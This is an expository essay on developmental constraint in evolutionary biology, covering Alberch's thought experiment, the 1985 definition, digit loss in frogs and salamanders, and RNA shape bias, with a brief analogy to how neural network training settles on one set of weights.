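# Developmental constraint since 1985: its definitions and kinds, and their use in explaining neural network training

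## Variation, selection and the search for limits on form before 1985

A developmental constraint is a bias or limit on the variant forms that an organism's development can produce. Evolutionary biologists use the concept when they ask why living things have the forms they have and not others that are easy to imagine. The usual answer is that the missing forms did worse under natural selection and died out. Biologists who invoke constraint reply that some of these forms may never have arisen, because a group's embryos cannot grow into them. The definition that most later authors cite dates from 1985, but biologists were already arguing over the idea in the 1970s.

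### Evolution in two steps

In every generation, forms arise that differ from the usual one. Some of these variants then leave more offspring than others, either because their features help them survive or reproduce, which is natural selection, or by luck, which is genetic drift. Brigandt points out in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability* that selection requires variation to already exist, so a form that development cannot produce stays absent however strongly selection would have favoured it.

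New variants arise when mutation changes an organism's genotype, or genetic make-up, more or less at random. But selection acts on the phenotype, the organism's observable features, such as its shape or behaviour. Development, the process by which a fertilised egg becomes an adult, links the two. Draghi and Wagner (2008) define the genotype–phenotype map as a set of rules that relate genotypes to the range of phenotypes they can produce. This map can be very uneven. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis found that random mutation produces some biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a computer model of evolution, many orders of magnitude more often than others.

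Biologists use a morphospace to list conceivable forms, including those that do not exist. Each axis is a measurable feature, so each form is a point. Coiled shells are the textbook case, and *The evolutionary biology of constraint* describes how three numbers generate them: how fast the growing edge of the shell widens, how fast it moves down the axis of coiling, and how fast it moves away from that axis. Changing these numbers turns a snail into a clam, an ammonite or a brachiopod. A cube with the three numbers as its sides contains every possible coiled shell. Actual species fill rather little of it, and the plot alone does not explain why the rest is empty.

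### The assumption under attack

If variants are abundant, differ only slightly from their parents, and are equally likely in every direction of morphospace, any population contains some individuals that are slightly longer, flatter or more tightly coiled than the rest, and selection can favour any of them. The population moves in whichever direction fitness rises most steeply, so someone who knew the fitness of every form could predict its path without knowing anything about development. If instead nearly all variants lie along one line, the population can move only along that line, even if fitness rises faster in another direction. Predicting its path then requires knowing about development as well as fitness.

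Critics found this assumption of even variation throughout mid-century evolutionary theory. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024), in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, attribute it to population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change. Hordijk and Altenberg (2019) call it the "pan-variationist" paradigm and credit the zoologist Rupert Riedl with a pioneering break from it in the 1970s. Riedl argued that if selection could reshape every feature freely, it would have erased the anatomical traces of ancestry that biologists use to work out which species are related.

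These descriptions come from opponents, and few people held the assumption in so extreme a form. Amundson (1994) notes in *Two Concepts of Constraint* that even committed believers in the power of selection did not think organisms could evolve whatever they needed. The more defensible charge is that evolutionary theory had no place for development. The Modern Synthesis, which joined Darwin's natural selection to Mendel's genetics in the first half of the twentieth century, left embryology out. The embryologist Viktor Hamburger complained that its architects had treated development as a "black box". Some of them defended the omission. In his preface to Love's *Conceptual Change in Biology* (2015), Amundson recalls an argument from the 1980s that development is irrelevant to evolution because development concerns proximate causes (how this body comes to be built), while evolution concerns ultimate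 causes (why the lineage has such bodies at all). That conclusion is at least arguable if variation is even, but if development makes variation uneven, the way a body grows is part of the reason the lineage has it.

### Gould and Lewontin, and the Dahlem conference

The phrase "developmental constraint" reached a wide audience through a 1979 paper by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin. They criticised what they called the adaptationist programme, the habit of explaining each feature of an organism as something selection had shaped for a purpose. When one such explanation failed, they complained, its defenders replaced it with another and still assumed that the feature was an adaptation of some kind. Their best-known counterexample was the spandrels of a building, the tapering triangular spaces that form between rounded arches when a dome is set on them.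 Artists may decorate these spaces beautifully, but no one designed the building in order to have them. Gould and Lewontin argued that some features of organisms are likewise by-products of how a body is put together.

Commentators disagree about how much of Gould and Lewontin's paper concerned development. Brigandt takes the existence of developmental constraints to be its central argument. Amundson thinks the paper did not discuss them in much depth, and that philosophers therefore debated falsifiability and genetic drift and hardly noticed embryology. Gould and Lewontin's main concern does seem to have been the limits of selection's power. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller credit Pere Alberch and others with moving the term "developmental constraint" towards its later meaning, a limit on which variants arise in the first place.

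Alberch (1954–1998) was a Catalan biologist who worked mostly on amphibians. In July 1978, while still a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote to his adviser David Wake about a conference where he had met the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert. Wolpert expected the next breakthrough in biology to come from bringing development into evolutionary theory, and there was a plan to put him in touch with Gould and hold a small meeting, probably in Germany. Love, who prints the letter, traces the 1981 Dahlem conference to it.

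The conference took place in Berlin from 10 to 15 May 1981, with 48 participants from fields ranging from molecular biology to palaeontology. In the proceedings, *Evolution and Development*, Bonner (1982) described the century's main trend as the success of separate disciplines, first embryology and then genetics. The meeting was an attempt to reverse that trend. Participants split into four groups, on molecules, cells, life cycles and evolution, which differed widely in their confidence. The molecular group admitted that nobody knew how gene activity affects the development of an individual animal. The cell group thought that cell properties might set basic limits on both development and evolution, but wanted experiments before saying how. The evolution group, whose members included Gould and Alberch, declared that the origin of new structures could not be explained without development.

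Jeffrey Levinton, a reviewer, noticed that the people who studied mechanisms saw a wide gap between what they knew and anything that might help explain evolution, while the evolutionary biologists were already claiming that development could predict evolution's course. He wondered whether this claim was premature, although he found the evolution group's case compelling. Another reviewer objected that no defender of the Modern Synthesis had been there to answer, and Love largely grants the point. The conference settled very little, but it turned constraint from a complaint about adaptationism into a research question about embryos.

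### Alberch's thought experiment

The clearest statement of that question is in Alberch's own paper for the Dahlem volume. His set-up, which Amundson reproduces, is a plot of every observed form, with each form described by two measurements, *x* and *y*. The points fall into clusters with gaps between them. One cluster might be a species, such as the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and another a recurrent abnormality, such as the wingless mutant of the same fly. Alberch offered two extreme explanations for the gaps. Either the missing forms arose and selection eliminated them, or development cannot produce them.

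The plot cannot decide between these, since both predict exactly the pattern one sees. So Alberch proposed an intervention:

1. Take the members of a single cluster, A, and let them breed for many generations.
2. Reduce selection to a minimum. Mating is random, and nobody competes for anything.
3. Use mutagens to raise the amount of variation as far as possible.
4. Keep a record of malformed embryos that die, so that selection before birth does not go unnoticed.
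5. Plot the descendants on the same two axes.

On Alberch's first hypothesis, selection made the gaps, so without it the descendants spread out from A and fill the space smoothly. On his second hypothesis, development made the gaps, and the descendants remain clustered. Most of their clusters sit where the natural ones did, including some that the ancestors in A did not belong to. Most of the empty space stays empty, but a few small new clusters appear, made up of forms that development can produce but selection removes in the wild.

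Alberch leaned towards the second hypothesis. On that view, development produces the candidate forms, and selection removes those that do not function and determines which of the remaining clusters persist. He had already written in 1980 that "development non-randomly selects the players" and that selection then picks the winner.

Alberch's diagram has no axis for fitness. Evolutionary biologists can easily misread it because they are used to Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes, maps in which height stands for fitness and populations climb towards peaks. Amundson warns that seeing the clusters as peaks and the gaps as valleys already assumes the first hypothesis. In the imagined experiment, the experimenter has removed all differences in fitness, so any clustering that remains must have another cause.

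If descendants appear in a gap, development can produce forms there. An empty gap would support the development hypothesis less conclusively, because the experiment might have been too short or the mutagens might have caused too few kinds of mutation. Alberch also acknowledged that his hypotheses were extremes. Real development might fall between filling a gap smoothly and never producing the forms in it, for example by producing them once in a million births. Step 2 is also difficult in practice, because an experimenter can stop adults from competing but cannot switch off selection inside the embryo.

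### Evidence from malformations and missing toes

Nobody ran the experiment as described, but Alberch thought that partial versions of it occurred in nature. He favoured malformations because the same ones keep appearing even though many malformed animals die or leave no offspring, as Arantza Etxeberria and Laura Nuño de la Rosa explain in a chapter of Rasskin-Gutman and de Renzi's *Pere Alberch* (2009). Selection constantly works against these animals, so selection for usefulness cannot explain why the malformations recur. Alberch also found the same skeletal variants in species of *Bolitoglossa*, a genus of tropical salamanders, that are only distantly related.

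He and Emily Gale then looked for the pattern in the laboratory, in work published from 1983 onwards. They treated the limb buds of frogs and salamanders with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. The limbs grew smaller and lacked digits. Frogs tended to lose the first digit, and salamanders the fourth and fifth, at the opposite edge of the foot. Frog and salamander species that have lost digits during evolution have mostly lost the same ones. In each group, these digits form last and are the first to be lost when there are too few cells.

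This is good evidence that development shaped which digits disappeared, because colchicine's effects do not depend on what is useful to a frog. It is weaker evidence that other losses are impossible, since colchicine is only one kind of disturbance. Frietson Galis and colleagues later disputed the mechanism, arguing that evolving lineages lose a digit when its rudiment forms and is then destroyed, and that five digits persist because the genes involved have other effects on the body. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller answer that this may explain why digit number is hard to change, but not why frogs and salamanders lose digits from opposite sides.

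Defenders of the Modern Synthesis were unimpressed by the larger claim. Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin replied in 1982 that constraints had always been an integral part of neo-Darwinian theory. Brigandt finds this hard to reconcile with their own models, none of which took developmental constraints into account effectively. The reply that lasted was more modest. It held that constraints exist, but that their influence is comparatively small and selection usually overrides them. The colchicine results do not refute this claim, because it is about relative strength. To test it, the two sides would first have had to agree on what counts as a constraint. Lande and Alberch were among the nine authors who tried to settle that question in 1985.

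### A similar question about neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers set the weights by training. They choose a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples and includes any penalty terms they add. They also choose an optimizer, a rule that changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. In a large network, many different settings of the weights reach the same loss. Some of the differences are trivial, such as swapping two internal units along with all their connections, which leaves the network computing the same function. Others matter, because two networks can agree on every training example and still disagree on new ones. When training ends at one setting and not another, the reason may be a lower loss. If the losses are equal,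 the reason must be something else, perhaps where the weights started or how the optimizer changed them. As with the clusters in Alberch's plot, we can't tell which explanation is right from the finished network alone.

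## The 1985 definition of developmental constraint

Nine people wrote *Developmental Constraints and Evolution* (Maynard Smith, Burian and colleagues, 1985) after a conference on the subject at Mountain Lake, organised by Richard Burian, a philosopher of biology. The nine had not been allies. Russell Lande, who builds mathematical models of how selection changes measurable traits, had co-signed the 1982 reply arguing that constraints were already part of neo-Darwinian theory. John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into evolutionary biology, came from the same tradition. Alberch thought that development sets the range of possible forms. Brian Goodwin went further, and Amundson lists him among the more radical critics of neo-Darwinism. David Raup was a palaeontologist who had mapped the possible shapes of shells. Stuart Kauffman worked on self-organising systems, John Campbell on enzymes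 that alter genes, and Lewis Wolpert on how cells in an embryo form patterns.

Both sides could agree to the paper. Lande and Maynard Smith had to accept that development biases variation, but not that the bias is strong, and the paper gives selection a large part in explaining why species stay the same. For Alberch and Goodwin, the definition places constraint in the embryo, before selection has anything to act on. The paper also includes Kauffman's self-organising systems and Campbell's enzymes among the causes of constraint.

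Menser (2003), in *On the Evolutionary Significance of Developmental Constraints*, is suspicious of this agreement. Writers with views as different as Richard Dawkins's and Goodwin's cite the 1985 paper as the definitive treatment, and Menser thinks they can do so because its definition is so malleable. Their agreement alone is weak evidence of that, since people need a shared term for constraints even to disagree about how common they are. But parts of the definition can be read very broadly.

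### The wording

The nine authors defined a developmental constraint as either "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes" or a limitation on how far phenotypes can vary. In both cases the cause has to lie in the developmental system, in its composition, structure, dynamics or character.

Bias and limitation are separate claims. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a birth in some population yields the variant *x*. A limitation means that *p*(*x*) is zero for some imaginable form, whereas a bias only requires that some variants are more probable than others. Suppose one variant appears once in a thousand births and another once in a million. A population with ten thousand births per generation then produces, on average, ten of the common variant every generation and one of the rare variant every hundred generations. Both variants can develop, but selection has far more chances to act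 on the common one.

A single healthy specimen of a form refutes the claim of a limitation, that development cannot produce the form, but not the claim of a bias, that development makes the form less likely. Menser recounts that the nine authors illustrated this with palms. Palms lack secondary thickening, the process by which an oak's trunk grows wider each year, so their trunks are nearly uniform in width and usually don't branch. A few palms do branch, but the nine authors still counted the lack of thickening as a constraint because it makes one evolutionary path more likely than another, even if some lineage eventually takes the unlikely one.

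Every organism meets the requirement of bias, because no embryo produces all conceivable variants equally often. On this wording, developmental constraints exist everywhere and only their strength is open to dispute. Such a weak requirement probably made the definition easier to agree on. The definition also leaves unclear what an unbiased embryo would produce. Galis (2018), in *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*, defines constraint as restriction relative to a set of possible options, and the 1985 definition includes no such set.

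The word "production" in the definition places constraint before selection. When an embryo grows into a wingless fly, development has produced a variant, even if the fly starves the next day. A form is missing because of constraint only if embryos never or rarely grow into it. To decide this, a biologist doesn't need to know how well the form would have survived. The definition doesn't settle whether an embryo that starts to develop an unusual body and dies within days is a variant that selection removed or a failure of production.

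Among the causes, "composition" means the materials of the body, "structure" their arrangement, and "dynamics" the way the parts act on one another over time. "Character" is vague and seems to add little. Menser gives a good example of dynamics, taken from textbooks later than the 1985 paper. A hair follicle begins when a sheet of skin cells buckles inwards, and a feather when the sheet buckles outwards. The direction depends on how strongly filaments inside the cells contract. A mutation or a change in calcium concentration may alter that strength very slightly. If the sheet is close to the threshold, this slight change reverses the direction of buckling. There is no form in between, so smooth variation in the genes can produce a gap in the range of forms.

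A form may also be missing because the right mutation has not happened yet, or because the population is too small for rare variants to turn up. Neither is a developmental constraint. The list covers only what causes the bias now, not how the developmental system came to be that way, and the nine authors accepted that selection had built some constraints. Menser replies that even then the explanation must include development. If selection long ago left a lineage with embryos that can grow only one way, those embryos, not the ancient selection, now keep the form in place. This seems right, so a constraint can be important even if selection produced it.

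The definition does not refer to adaptation. An embryo that tends to produce useful variants is as constrained in this sense as one that tends to produce useless ones. The nine authors added that there is usually no reason to think a developmental mechanism arose because of the particular forms it makes easy to produce.

This neutrality conflicts with the word "constraint", which suggests an obstacle. Amundson, in *Why are developmental constraints “constraints”?*, traces the word to how evolutionary biologists pictured selection in the second half of the twentieth century, as a force that drives populations uphill. Because selection was already the driving force, the simplest way to add development to the picture was as something that resists. He points out that development enables evolutionary change as much as it limits it.

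### Where constraints come from

Menser sorts the causes that the paper discusses under four headings. One heading covers physical law and the properties of the materials organisms are made of. The paper's example is the lever. If a skeleton changes shape so that a limb moves faster, the limb exerts less force unless something else compensates. These constraints are universal, whereas others apply only to certain groups of organisms.

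The law of the lever fits the definition poorly. An embryo can grow a long, fast limb or a short, strong one, and the law only rules out a limb that combines the advantages of both. So the law limits what a limb can do, but development can still produce either form. Amundson complains that not all the constraints in the paper's catalogue are developmental, and the law of the lever looks like a good example of one that isn't.

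The next heading is the general behaviour of complex systems, which have many interacting parts. Such systems tend to settle into steady states, oscillate or carry waves, whatever their parts are made of. The nine authors saw this behaviour in heartbeats, nerve impulses and the folding movements of early embryos. They also used it to explain the coloured bands on snail shells, which result from waves of pigment formation in the mantle, the tissue that secretes the shell. Patterns with similar geometry appear on feathers and mammals' coats. If tissues generate these patterns easily, unrelated animals can have similar patterns that don't serve the same function.

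A more speculative example under this heading, which Menser connects with Kauffman, concerns cell types. As an embryo develops, each type of cell can turn directly into only a few of the more than a hundred stable types, usually one or two. Development therefore follows a branching path. A cell cannot jump to a distant branch, which restricts the changes possible at any given stage.

Another source of constraint is the way organisms store and retrieve genetic information. A favourable genotype may be out of reach because no series of available mutations leads to it, and the genetic machinery may produce some changes more often than others. Campbell's enzymes are an example, since they modify a gene in direct response to the environment. Menser doubts that this is a developmental constraint in any usual sense. The problem extends beyond these enzymes. Either the genetic machinery is part of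 the developmental system, and "developmental constraint" covers nearly everything that makes variation uneven before selection acts, or it is not, and the paper includes constraints that its definition excludes.

The remaining heading covers constraints that arise from the way one group of organisms develops. Most biologists mean this kind when they speak of developmental constraint. Examples are the lack of secondary thickening in palms and the order in which the toes of frogs and salamanders form, which Alberch and Gale had linked to the toes that each group loses. Most of what the nine authors wrote about selection concerns these constraints, because a lineage's way of developing evolves and selection may have helped to shape it.

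### Coiled shells

The paper includes a figure of the morphospace of coiled shells, the cube in which three numbers describe every possible coil. The numbers also describe how the shell grows, because a mollusc adds new shell at the open edge and leaves the older part in place. Steady rates of growth therefore produce a regular coil, and a change in one rate alters all the shell added afterwards. Like Alberch's plot, the figure leaves out fitness. Amundson explains that people who draw such figures believe that the way the shell grows permits some forms and forbids others.

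The shells are weaker evidence of constraint than they look, because the three-number rule generates the missing shells as readily as the existing ones. The geometry therefore doesn't rule them out. Evidence of a constraint would have to show that no mollusc's mantle can grow at the rates the missing shells require. There are at least two other explanations: the missing shells might work poorly for the animals, or, as Menser reports some biologists arguing, there may not have been enough time for them to evolve. Alberch's two hypotheses didn't include lack of time.

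Gould later found a firmer case in *Cerion*, a genus of land snails. According to Menser, adult *Cerion* shells vary little in overall size, while the size of the whorls, the turns of the coil, varies freely. A snail with large whorls reaches its final size after fewer turns, which makes its shell squatter. If selection favours large whorls, the population also gets squat shells, whether or not squatness is useful. Likewise, if selection favours squat shells, the population also gets large whorls. Gould could see this link in the snails he measured, so his argument does not depend on interpreting an empty region. It does depend on the narrow range of adult sizes, which selection may maintain, perhaps because of predators or temperature. Selection and growth would then produce the link together.

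### Telling constraint from selection

The nine authors tried to separate the two mainly by asking whether a trait still shows heritable variation, differences that parents pass on to their offspring. They applied this to stasis, the long periods in which a lineage hardly changes. Animal breeders have a formula for the role of heritable variation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is the difference between the trait's average among the animals that breed and its average in the whole population. *R* is the resulting change in that average in the next generation. The heritability, *h*², is the proportion of the trait's variation that comes from additive genetic effects, which parents pass on to their offspring. If the breeding animals are 5 millimetres longer than average and *h*² is 0.4, their offspring will be about 2 millimetres longer than the old average. If *h*² is zero, the average does not change,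 however strict the selection.

Suppose a trait has stayed the same for a million years but still varies heritably today. Development can produce alternatives, so something else must be keeping the trait the same. It might be stabilising selection, which removes individuals at both extremes, or selection that keeps reversing direction as the environment changes. The nine authors concluded that developmental constraint is not needed to explain this kind of stasis. If the trait has no heritable variation, selection cannot change it, and a constraint keeps it as it is. The two-sided symmetry of most animal bodies might be an example. But according to Menser, the authors thought such cases were less common than biologists had supposed.

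The main advantage of this test is that a breeder can measure heritability without knowing what the trait is for. The test is much better at showing that variation exists than that it doesn't. If a biologist examines 3,000 embryos and doesn't find a variant, the variant could still occur as often as about once in a thousand embryos, by the statistical rule of three. Studying living animals also shows what development can produce now, which may differ from what it could produce when the stasis began.

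The test also addresses only half of the definition. Heritable variation in a trait shows that development does not fix the trait completely, which rules out a total limitation but not a strong bias. Legs that vary by a few millimetres in each generation do not show that embryos could produce legs twice as long. Looking at traits one at a time can also mislead. A population might have heritable variation in both arm length and leg length, but if the two always vary together, none of that variation would produce longer arms with shorter legs. In *Cerion*, whorl size and shell height both vary, but a snail of ordinary adult size cannot combine large whorls with a tall shell.

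A further complication is that selection can use up the variation it acts on. According to the nine authors, stabilising selection may hold a trait steady until no heritable variation remains, after which the trait persists because of constraint. The same unchanging trait would then have different explanations at different times. Menser cites laboratory studies in which stabilising selection narrowed the visible range of a trait but left plenty of genetic variation, which makes this shift from selection to constraint look less common.

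Stabilising selection can also make a form look impossible. Kangaroos might eventually do better by running on two legs than by leaping, but intermediate forms would leap worse before they could run well, so selection removes them. Development may still be able to produce these forms. The barrier is not absolute, since tree kangaroos have taken to climbing. To distinguish selection from developmental constraint, someone would have to look for intermediate forms among newborn kangaroos, before selection had removed them, because under either explanation they would be missing among wild adults.

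Comparisons between populations provide another kind of evidence. Many wild populations look very uniform, but when a mutation disrupts an important feature, the individuals that carry it often differ widely from one another. This suggests that normal development was hiding existing differences, a form of buffering that biologists call canalisation. Males of some Hawaiian fruit flies use bristles on their legs in courtship. The number of bristles varies much more in a recently evolved row than in the older row beside it, possibly because development of the older row has had more time to become buffered. Unlike a simple count of existing forms, these comparisons are good evidence that development is suppressing variation, but they don't show why it came to do so. Selection for reliable development could produce the same pattern.

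When a limit follows from physical law, a biologist can work it out without measuring heritability or knowing anything about the lineage's past. But the calculation depends on assumptions about what else can change. In the lever example, a larger muscle would restore the lost force. Physics alone seems able to explain few of the gaps that interested Alberch.

### What the nine authors left open

They wrote that developmental constraints "undoubtedly play a significant role in evolution", but they found little agreement on how important that role is compared with selection, drift and other causes. They thought that in many cases it is difficult or even impossible to separate the contribution of development from that of selection. This was the paper's largest gap, and it meant that the paper did not refute the neo-Darwinians' more modest reply that constraints exist but selection usually overrides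 them.

They did challenge one argument behind that reply. Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two founders of population genetics, had argued that a bias in variation cannot drive evolution against selection. Suppose that mutation turns one version of a gene into another in one birth out of 100,000, and that carriers of the new version leave 1 per cent fewer offspring. In the simplest model, with one copy of each gene per individual, the new version settles at a frequency of about one in a thousand, the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage, so steady mutation in one direction has almost no effect. But the calculation applies only where selection opposes the bias. When two variants would both be improvements, and development produces one far more often, the common one may spread before the other appears. According to Menser, the nine authors relied chiefly on biases in the genetic system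 and on selection among cells and chromosomes within the body, and less on how the embryo grows.

Menser reads the paper as ultimately favoring selection, despite its attention to embryos. He is right about the heritable-variation test, which attributes stasis to selection wherever a trait still varies, even though selection and a strong developmental bias could both be acting. His reading fits the definition less well, since the definition favors neither selection nor development.

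Amundson objects instead that the paper is "too cooperative", because it gives readers no sense of why neo-Darwinians would question the significance of these constraints. He refers such readers to authors who openly criticise neo-Darwinism, including Goodwin. His complaint is fair, since Lande and Alberch could both accept the definition without giving up any of what divided them. The definition also did not end the uncertainty about the term. *Developmental Constraints in a Comparative Framework*, a later review of changes in the number of finger and toe bones, starts from continuing doubts about how to define developmental constraints and how to turn them into testable hypotheses.

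## Universal and local constraints

The 1985 paper calls some constraints universal and others local. Its universal constraints include the law of the lever, which no animal has ever escaped. The palms' lack of secondary thickening is a local constraint that limits branching, though a few palms do branch.

In the definitions Menser reports, a universal constraint follows from the laws of physics or the properties of materials, so it holds for anything built from those materials, including a crane. A local constraint holds only for certain groups of organisms, because of some feature particular to them. Menser finds no universal constraints beyond those of physics and materials. The general behaviour of complex systems, such as the waves that produce the bands on snail shells, also seems to impose universal constraints, since it doesn't depend on ancestry.

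Suppose a leg acts as a lever, with a muscle pulling on it at a distance *a* from the joint and the foot at a distance *b* from the joint. If the muscle pulls at right angles with force *F* and speed *v*, the foot pushes with force *F* × *a*/*b* and moves at speed *v* × *b*/*a*. With *a* at 2 centimetres and *b* at 20, a pull of 500 newtons becomes a push of 50 newtons, and the foot moves ten times as fast as the muscle shortens. If the muscle attaches at 1 centimetre instead, the foot moves twice as fast as before but pushes with only 25 newtons. The foot's force times its speed is always *Fv*, because *a* and *b* cancel. A lineage can evolve a stronger muscle, but changing the leg's proportions cannot increase both force and speed.

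### Scope and strength

"Developmental Constraints and Evolution" (1985) describes universal and local constraints as the ends of a continuum. Its example is the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Most can exist in two mirror-image forms, L and D, and all living species build their proteins from the L form. No law of physics requires this, and both forms were present early in the history of life. The restriction therefore looks like an accident that became fixed, presumably because the rest of the cell's machinery came to depend on it. It now holds as widely as the law of the lever, but it might still be possible to break.

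Menser distinguishes how many groups a constraint covers from how firmly it binds them, since the two need not go together. The link between whorl size and shell shape in *Cerion* covers a single genus of snails, but Menser considers it unbreakable within that genus. Part of the link is geometric, because a shell of fixed size has fewer whorls if the whorls are larger. The rest comes from ancestry, since young *Cerion* grow first into a flat button and then into a barrel, which other coiled animals need not do. The amino acid case has wide scope but uncertain strength, so a single line from local to universal can't represent both cases properly.

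### Toes in frogs and salamanders

Alberch and Gale's colchicine experiments are the most cited evidence for a local constraint. Limb buds that colchicine left short of cells tended to lose the same toes that each group has lost in evolution, digit I in frogs and digits IV and V in salamanders. The match was less close for individual toe bones than for whole toes, but it mostly held.

Nuño de la Rosa and Müller explain that when cells run short, both frogs and salamanders lose the toes that form last before they lose any others. The two groups differ only in the order in which their toes form. As in *Cerion*, a local constraint results when a more general rule acts on a feature that one lineage happens to have.

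The rule also explains how selection and development can both contribute to the loss of a toe. Selection might favour a smaller body for reasons unrelated to feet. The smaller limb buds would then have fewer cells, and the order in which toes develop would determine which one was lost. The particular mutation matters little, because a change in how fast cells divide, how they stick together or how they migrate can reduce the number of cells and remove the same toe.

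Galis, van Alphen and Metz (2002) asked in *Why Five Fingers?* why the amniotes, the group that includes reptiles, birds and mammals, seem never to have evolved a true extra digit from their five-digit ancestors. Development can produce extra digits, since between one and two human babies in every thousand are born with an extra finger or toe. Extra digits would also be useful to some animals. Moles dig with an additional digit-like bone, pandas grip with enlarged wrist bones, and sea turtles have a similar support in their flippers.

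Galis and colleagues explain this constraint by pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several parts of the body. Amniote limbs take shape while many parts of the embryo are exchanging chemical signals. In mice this period runs from about day 7 to day 11, and the first traces of the digits appear on days 10 and 11. A mutation that alters the number of digits at this time is likely to damage something else. In guinea pigs, one copy of a mutation called *Px* produces extra toes and no other obvious defect, but two copies cause abnormalities in almost every organ. The human evidence is less clear, because doctors find no other abnormality in 85 per cent of babies with an extra toe. Galis and colleagues suspect that checks at birth miss many problems.

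Their other objection is that evolving lineages lose a digit only after its rudiment has formed in the embryo. An opossum embryo has full-sized rudiments of all five fingers, but the first and fifth are small in the juvenile. Embryos of the frog *Pelobates fuscus* still form a rudiment of a fifth finger that the adult lacks. This evidence counts against Alberch and Gale's mechanism if a shortage of cells is supposed to keep the rudiment from forming at all.

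Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that pleiotropy does not explain why the two groups lose toes from opposite edges of the foot. They also point out that a rudiment may stop growing because too few of its cells divide, which would fit Alberch's account even where a rudiment forms.

The reply is right about pleiotropy, but Galis and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the order of loss. They suggested that the last digit to form is the easiest to remove because the fewest later steps depend on it and it is usually the smallest. Since digits form in a different order in frogs and salamanders, this predicts the same pattern of losses as Alberch and Gale's explanation. The colchicine experiments show that a shortage of cells is enough to remove the toes each group tends to lose, but not that evolving lineages lost them that way. Both sides still agree that the order in which a group's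 toes develop determines which ones it loses, so the constraint is local under either explanation.

### How local constraints arise, last and break

Fusco (2001), in *How many processes are responsible for phenotypic evolution?*, adopted the distinction from the 1985 paper and Resnik (1995) and added how long each kind of constraint can last. A local constraint depends on a particular group's current ways of inheriting and developing, so it may last for only a limited period of evolution. A universal constraint follows directly from physics and chemistry and could last forever. Fusco, too, treated the two kinds as ends of a continuum.

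Fusco traced local constraints to two overlapping sources. One is what parents pass on, which includes the layout of the egg as well as the genes. In most animals other than mammals, proteins and RNA that the mother stored in the egg control how fast the early embryo divides and where its cells lie. The other is the way genes and cells interact once development is under way. Fusco admitted that biologists had no general theory of these interactions. But very different disturbances often lead to the same few defects, which suggests that the interactions themselves restrict the outcome.

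Either source may owe something to past selection. Fusco uses Resnik's term "historical constraints" for limits that selection has built up over a lineage's evolution. If all local constraints were of this kind, a neo-Darwinian could accept them all as delayed effects of selection. That would fit Resnik's view, as reported by Menser, that the 1985 paper never challenged neo-Darwinism. The amino acids give reason to doubt that all local constraints are of this kind, since nothing shows that selection preferred the L form when life began to use it.

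A local constraint lasts when later steps in development come to depend on the feature. Galis and colleagues argue that embryos still build finger rudiments that the adult will not have because the signals involved in building them are part of a chain that other organs need. The constraint should weaken once fewer parts depend on the feature, which can be tested in amphibians. In amphibians with aquatic larvae, limbs generally develop after the period of intense signalling has ended. Experimenters have grafted amphibian limb buds onto the head, where they grew into limbs that could move.

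As this account predicts, amphibians vary more than amniotes in the number of their finger and toe bones and in the small bones of the wrist and ankle. Many frogs also have a small digit-like structure beside the first finger or toe. Galis and colleagues count these structures as true digits, which would give many frogs six toes and make them an example of a broken constraint. Other anatomists disagree. If they are right, amphibians show only that the constraint is looser in them than in amniotes.

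A lineage can also get round a constraint without breaking it. The mole's extra bone does some of the work of a sixth finger, but the number of true fingers stays at five. Parrots and woodpeckers evolved a firmer grip on branches by turning a second toe backwards instead of growing a new one. Biologists who looked only at what these feet can do might conclude that no constraint existed, even though it influenced which solution evolved.

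### A bias in RNA shapes

RNA is a chain molecule built from four kinds of units, and many RNAs function by folding into a particular shape. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, asked why living things use so few of the possible shapes. The sequence of units serves as the genotype and the pattern of bonds in the folded chain as the phenotype, so a computer can calculate the effect of any mutation.

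The team generated random sequences of six lengths without regard to fitness, predicted how each would fold, and grouped similar folds into broad shapes. They took natural sequences of the same lengths from RNAcentral, a public database, removed duplicates, and predicted and grouped their folds in the same way. The grouping was finer for the two shortest lengths.

| Length | Random sequences | Natural sequences | Natural shapes | Natural shapes also found at random | Possible shapes (estimate) | Correlation of log frequencies |
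|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 million | 3,160 | 18 | 18 | 10⁴ | 0.92 |
| 55 | 5 million | 8,619 | 63 | 63 | 10⁷ | 0.93 |
| 70 | 1 million | 78,075 | 16 | 16 | 10⁶ | 0.94 |
| 85 | 1 million | 76,143 | 25 | 24 | 10⁸ | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1 million | 20,314 | 35 | 35 | 10⁹ | 0.95 |
| 126 | 1 million | 14,318 | 68 | 68 | 10¹² | 0.92 |

Random sampling produced 224 of the 225 natural shapes. At length 126, there are about 7 × 10⁷⁵ possible sequences, but sampling a million was enough to find every shape in the database. The last column compares each shape's frequency among random sequences with its frequency among natural ones. The shapes that random sequences produce most often are generally also the ones that organisms use most.

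Dingle and colleagues explain this by how long shapes take to appear. The number of generations before a shape first appears in a population is roughly proportional to 1/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of random sequences that fold into it. If one sequence in a thousand folds into one shape and one in a trillion into another, the rarer shape takes about a billion times longer to appear. By then selection will probably have established a common shape that works well enough and begun refining its sequence.

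The agreement has some weak points. The same program folded both sets of sequences, so its errors could make them look more alike than they are, although the team found a similar pattern in a second database, where shapes were determined by comparing related sequences. The first database may also overrepresent molecules that interest researchers, and the team found one clear case, the cloverleaf shape of transfer RNA. Removing duplicates doesn't remove near-copies that different species inherited from a common ancestor, so the natural sequences are not independent trials. Nobody knows how well the trillion or so missing shapes would work. The results are strong evidence that the bias influences which shapes organisms use, but weaker evidence for the team's claim that natural selection is not the ultimate cause of the pattern.

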